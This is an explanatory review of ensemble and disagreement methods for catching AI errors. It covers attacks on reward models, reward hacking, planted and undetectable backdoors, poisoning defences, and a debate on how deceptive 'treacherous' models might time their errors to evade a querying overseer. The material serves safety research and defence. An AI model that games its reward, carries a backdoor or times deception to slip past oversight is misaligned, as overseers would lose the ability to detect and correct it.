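A higher correlation increases the error that remains after averaging and reduces the disagreement. With four judges and a variance of 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 raises the variance of the averaged error from 0.25 to 0.93 and lowers the disagreement from 0.75 to 0.075.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If a response's true quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. The four rewards of 3.9 for response C fit a quality of 3.9 with no errors just as well as a quality of 0 that every member overrates by 3.9. Only outside evidence, such as a human check or a verified answer, can distinguish these two cases.

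Dividing $\sigma^2$ by the variance of the averaged error gives the number of independent judges the ensemble is worth, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$. The same expression appears under the square root in the linear model of transfer between classifiers. In tests on learned reward models, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8. The four judges may have been worth somewhat more than measured, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge and show that random noise in that reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

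The benefit is even smaller under search. If the errors have normal-like tails, the expected overestimate of the best of *K* responses is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\ln K}$, apart from any constant offset. With $K = 32$ and $\sigma = 1$, this bound is 2.63 for one judge and 2.15 for an ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent judges.

In a test on school mathematics problems with known answers, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Selecting answers by the mean score of five judges raised the share of problems with a correct selected answer by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced the overestimate of the selected answers. The mean score picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and the minimum score for 10.8%, a difference of one problem, and no other rule clearly beat the mean.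 Nearly 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of the problems that had one. The answers came from one weak model on one task, so the results do not show how the rules rank in general.

### Using disagreement to find bad outputs

Disagreement can also help developers find a reward model's weaknesses before a policy exploits them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method called Adv-RM that trains a language model to attack a target reward model, $R_1$, with the help of a second, $R_2$. The attacking model seeks the response that maximises

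$$R_1(y)-\lambda R_2(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(y)>T,$$

where $T$ is the average reward that $R_1$ gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. The attack thus looks for responses like B, which one model rates highly and another does not.

The attack's success depends heavily on the weight λ. If λ is 1, the attack can find a good response that both models score highly but not equally. Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 8 to 12, which reward a low score from $R_2$ much more than a high score from $R_1$. In a test with a gold model, the attack succeeded on 92.9% of training prompts, but on only 16.4% when the two models had equal weights. Success meant that the target scored the response above average while the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below. Disagreement alone was therefore a poor guide to bad responses, and most of the gain came from requiring a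 low score from $R_2$.

The researchers then attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacking response to an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Target | Human judges (%) | DeepSeek-R1 as judge (%) | Llama 405B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
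| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The Skywork model gave high rewards to responses that just repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron could reward long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model rewarded text without punctuation. The 24% figure is notable because the judge and the target are both Llama models. They may share a weakness that people and DeepSeek-R1 do not have, in which case an ensemble of the two would have missed many of these responses.

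Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicted the gold score. For ordinary responses, the correlation was −0.05, so penalising disagreement would mostly add noise to the reward. For responses from the attacking model, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. High disagreement can therefore be a useful warning, even if small differences mean little.

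To repair a reward model, Adv-RM adds about 1,000 pairs to the model's training data, each marking a response found by the attack as worse than an ordinary one. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired models ran for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, and they did at least as well as policies trained on ensembles using the mean or a penalty on the standard deviation. The complete process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Its main weakness, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attack cannot find a response that every reward model overrates, so the repaired model gets no training example to correct the error.

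### Why staying close to a predictor can fail

The KL penalty that Coste and colleagues needed with PPO has its own weakness, because it keeps the policy close to a model that predicts human behaviour, not to the behaviour itself. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examined the case where this predictor is a Bayesian mixture.

Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The predictor is still an excellent imitation, with the person diverging from it by only 0.001 nats. An agent that always takes the action diverges from the predictor by $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite. A limit of 7 nats on divergence from the predictor would therefore allow this agent.

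Over a long run, the agent can incur this divergence once and then behave freely. The mixture always keeps some weight on programs that copy the person until a new event and then change policy. Following one that takes Δ extra bits to describe adds at most Δ bits of divergence, however long the run lasts. For 20 extra bits, this limit is 13.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policy of this kind scores almost as high as possible on the agent's flawed objective. Its Δ depends on the lengths of the programs that describe the objective, the event and a target score, plus a constant, but not on how safe the person's behaviour was.

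More training data barely help, because the agent can wait for a simple event that has not happened yet. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any outcome) instead is worse. Under that limit, even with a perfect imitation of the person, only actions that maximise the flawed objective become more likely.

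In the experiment where an agent playing a teacher learned to say nothing, the divergence from changing its behaviour was likewise incurred only once. With a limit of 10 nats instead of 20, the agent still moved towards silence, and an automated judge preferred the unmodified model 84.7% of the time. An event with a probability of $e^{-10}$ happens about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond to a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the model. Longer conversations with the same total limit had at least as large a share of empty replies despite a lower average divergence per token, so a limit that looks strict per token can allow a permanent change in behaviour.

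Their alternative is to keep the agent close to the imitation learner's minimum instead of the average. As long as the person's true policy is in the top set, an agent's divergence from the minimum is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the example, the minimum for the forbidden action is zero, so the agent cannot take it under any finite limit. When no acceptable action is left, the agent asks for help, as the imitation learner does.

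Nobody has tested this alternative on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it well. The argument that the other method fails also concerns an idealised predictor, and the experiment confirmed only part of it. The theorem assumes a policy that is simple because it maximises the reward, whereas silence earned a high reward but was simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues add that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves. An ensemble of predictors could directly use the lowest probability any member gives an action, but if every member gave the forbidden action a probability of one in a thousand, the 7-nat limit would again allow it.

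## Members that err on purpose

The shared errors in the earlier experiments were accidents of training. Someone can also plant an error in a member, and in theory a model could err deliberately to pursue its own goal. Ordinary tests are less likely to reveal either kind of error, because it can be confined to situations that the tests do not include.

Researchers call a planted error of this kind a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a faint pattern, and on those it gives the output the attacker chose. The effect on a disagreement detector depends on how many members share the backdoor. If one of five has it, a triggered input makes that member disagree with the others, but if all five have it, they give the same wrong answer and the detector accepts it.

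### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A developer who examines each member before deployment may still miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that detecting one can be infeasible. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants advice on how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan.

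The first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check that runs beside the classifier and decides the output when an input contains a valid signature. If one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, then no efficient algorithm without the key can find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This holds even for an algorithm that can read the classifier's code, although someone reading the code might notice the signature check.

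The second construction hides the backdoor from such a reader too. It applies to simple networks with a random first layer and a trained last layer. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding a secret vector to an input then flips the sign of every first-layer feature, which flips the classification. An inspector would have to solve lattice problems to tell this network from one without the backdoor, and cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. The proof does not cover deep networks in which gradient descent trains every layer. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who has one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector.

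Neither proof rules out detecting the backdoor by comparing the members' outputs while the model is running. The proofs concern an inspector who has no triggered input, whereas a disagreement detector receives one as soon as the attacker uses the backdoor. If independent suppliers trained the other members, the attacker's small change to the input would probably not affect them, and the tampered member's output would differ from theirs. Consensus sampling relies on a similar assumption, that enough of its models are safe. But a single supplier who trains every member can make the same key work on all of them, even if their random seeds differ, because the supplier chooses the random numbers.

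### Giving each training example to one member

Some attackers cannot change the training code but can poison the training data by adding examples to it. Every member of a standard deep ensemble trains on all the data, including any poisoned examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed an ensemble that uses each example to train only one member.

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends on nothing but that example, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* partitions.
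2. Train one member on each partition, using a procedure whose result depends only on the partition's contents.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting an example changes one partition and therefore at most one member. If that member switches from the winning class to the runner-up, the winner's lead shrinks by two votes. Let $n_c$ be the winner's votes and $n_{c'}$ those of another class. The other class cannot overtake the winner after up to

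$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - n_{c'} - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours the other class and 0 if it favours the winner. The guarantee for the prediction is the smallest of these values over all the other classes.

If 50 members vote 35 to 10, with the other five votes scattered, twelve insertions or deletions can at worst make the vote 23 to 22, so the result does not change. The guarantee covers only six altered examples, because altering an example counts as both a deletion and an insertion: the altered version may have a different hash and be assigned to another partition.

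Random seeds provide no such limit, since members that differ only in their seeds all train on the poisoned example, which could change every vote. Ordinary resampling helps little, because each resample has about a 63% chance of containing a given example. The poisoned example would therefore reach about 32 of the 50 members, far more than the 12 the vote can tolerate. Levine and Feizi gave each member its own seed because this made the members' outputs less correlated and the ensemble more accurate, but their proof doesn't depend on the seeds.

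The same reasoning applies to attacks on the disagreement signal. An attacker who makes nine insertions can change at most nine of the 50 members. For all 50 to agree on a wrong answer, at least 41 must already give that answer when trained on clean data.

The drawback is that each member trains on very little data. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the ensemble still provably classifies half of the test images correctly.

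| Dataset | Members | Average member's accuracy (%) | Ensemble's accuracy (%) | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |

In an ensemble of 50 members, each member trains on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble then classifies 70% of images correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary deep network trained on all the data. Nine changes amount to only 0.018% of the training set. Such weak members also often disagree on clean images, so their disagreement would be a poor detection signal.

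This drawback may be largely unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit when its members use the most data-efficient learning method available.

Accuracy improves greatly if the attacker can change only the labels. The members can then share features learned from all the images without their labels, and each member uses only its own partition's labels for the final training step. On CIFAR-10, a version with 1,000 members was 89.02% accurate, and for at least half of the test images it was guaranteed to tolerate 392 changed training labels. This guarantee holds only if the training images are clean, because every member depends on the same features. Members fine-tuned from one pretrained language model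 have a similar weakness, since a backdoor in that model could reach them all however carefully the developer partitions the fine-tuning data.

Deep Partition Aggregation does not protect against adversarial examples, because the ensemble sends each test input to every member. An attacker can change all 50 votes by altering the input, without touching the training data. If the altered input produces a vote of 35 to 10 for the wrong class, the theorem still applies and guarantees that 12 insertions cannot correct the error.

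Triggers are a partial exception. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to triggered test inputs if the trigger would have no effect without poisoned training data. Members trained on clean data would then vote for the correct class despite the trigger, and a few poisoned examples cannot overturn a large enough majority.

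### Retraining a suspect model and comparing

Partitioning requires control over training. Someone who receives a finished model can instead use it to train other models for comparison. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) used a game between an attacker and a defender to analyse when this works.

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an ordinary function *f* from a known class.
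2. Chance selects one input from the source as the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

The trigger has to be random and chosen after *f*. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has a backdoor and remove it, and the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original.

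The defender labels $m-1$ random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output. If $m$ is about 1/(5ε), each sample has at most a one in five chance of containing any input that the backdoor affects. Most of the new functions are therefore trained without any such input, much as most members in Deep Partition Aggregation are trained without a given poisoned example.

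If the class has VC dimension *d*, the best learning method mislabels a new input with probability at most $d/m$. Given enough votes, the whole defence fails with probability at most about $3d/m$, or $15d\varepsilon$. If *d* is 10 and ε is one in a million, each new function needs about 200,000 labelled inputs (*m*), and with 2,000 votes the chance of failure is provably below 0.02%.

The bound is much less useful for neural networks because their VC dimension is large. If *d* is a billion, the bound guarantees nothing unless the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 15 billion. Christiano and colleagues proved that no defence for a whole class can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The attacker can take *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way and change the label of one of them, and the defender can't infer the change from the other labels.

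Computation is also an obstacle, because the learning method behind the general bound takes exponential time. A polynomial-time version exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently. None exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which contains almost any practical program, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can use these tools to hide the special treatment of the trigger inside the code.

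A defence can sometimes take less computation than comparison does. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can count the splits an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs pass through 20 or more splits. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must usually lie that deep in the tree, so a long path may indicate one. Christiano and colleagues, who know of few defences of this kind, call them mechanistic because they examine how the model reached its output.

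Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, obtained a result more favourable to defenders for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned examples. In this case, the attacker's training run is a method for learning the rule that determines which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can repeat it and recover the rule. The attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. This does not contradict the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, because those enter through the training randomness or the weights.

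Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret behind the trigger rule was a single input position, but both stayed at chance when it was a fully random key. With exact labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Labels from an existing trigger-recovery tool were less efficient, especially for complex rules.

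The defender still needs examples known to contain the trigger, and such examples may not exist until an attack has happened. These experiments use the second model to recover the trigger rule and do not test whether separately trained members would disagree on a triggered input.

### When a model chooses the moment

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why the center's researchers studied this game. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. The article calls the analogy instructive but flawed. In deceptive alignment, nobody picks the trigger at random. Christiano and colleagues also find learning-based defences against deceptive alignment unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. Retrained models might therefore become deceptive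 too, and a detector that looks for disagreement between models would help only if they erred at different times.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen debated whether "treacherous" hypotheses, programs containing an agent that chooses when to err, would spread out their errors. In Christiano's hard case for the Bayesian learner, the bad hypotheses do this so that the learner has to query a person at every step. The learner still avoids catastrophe, so the problem is the number of queries it needs to stay safe.

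Cohen argued that no individual treacherous hypothesis would gain by helping to spread out the errors. Spreading them out uses up people's willingness to answer queries, but this benefits only the hypotheses that have not yet erred. One that errs early triggers a query and loses its weight, so it gets no share of the benefit. Cohen therefore expected many treacherous hypotheses to err at the same few important moments. If a million of them erred at only 100 different moments, about 100 queries would be enough to expose them all.

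Christiano replied that a competent hypothesis would avoid a moment when others were likely to trigger a query. Suppose that success at moment *t* is worth $V_t$ and that a query prevents it with probability $q_t$. The expected gain is

$$(1-q_t)\,V_t.$$

If the chance of a query at an important moment is 99.99%, that moment must be worth 10,000 times as much as an unguarded one to be equally attractive. Self-interest alone would then lead treacherous hypotheses to err at different moments. Christiano also considered an overseer who will answer at most a billion queries and faces two billion treacherous hypotheses. At least one of the two billion best opportunities must have a query probability of no more than 50%, so a hypothesis could expect to gain at least half the value of the least attractive of those opportunities. He acknowledged that the argument was not fully formal.

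Cohen objected that the learner decides whether to query after seeing the hypotheses' predictions. A hypothesis therefore cannot disagree with the others without being checked, because the disagreement itself causes the query. Under the minimum rule, the objection holds as long as the true policy stays in the top set.

But this reply also weakens Cohen's first argument. If the expected gain is zero at every moment, a treacherous hypothesis gains no more by erring at an important moment than at a trivial one, so its incentives can't be used to predict how the errors will be spread. The number of queries then depends on how the prior weights programs that err at different times. A fixed limit on queries would make Christiano's argument relevant again, since the learner would eventually have to act without asking. Cohen preferred to limit the long-run share of steps that need a query.

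The two also disagreed about how many such programs there could be. Cohen noted that a single treacherous hypothesis takes only one query to stop, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that if it is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding bits to it gives about $2^{100}$ variants that are no longer than the honest one. Variants that differ only in meaningless bits all err at the same moment, so one query exposes them all. More queries are needed only if the extra bits change when a variant errs, but 100 bits are enough to specify $2^{100}$ different times.

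Evan Hubinger raised the possibility that treacherous hypotheses might cooperate by imitating the honest one until it dropped out of the top set, then all erring at once. Cohen answered that the honest hypothesis would not drop out if alpha were low enough. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that treacherous models might coordinate because their goals partly overlap, so each would rather another succeed than all of them fail. Cohen thought this unlikely, because a world shaped by one such model would probably contain little that another valued.

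Cohen's replies do not apply to an ensemble of five neural networks, which may have no honest member. If one network is honest and right on an input where the other four err, the disagreement can still expose them. But if all five have learned to err on the same cue, they will agree without coordinating. Partitioning the training data would not prevent this if each network can learn the cue, such as a sign that training is over, from its own partition.
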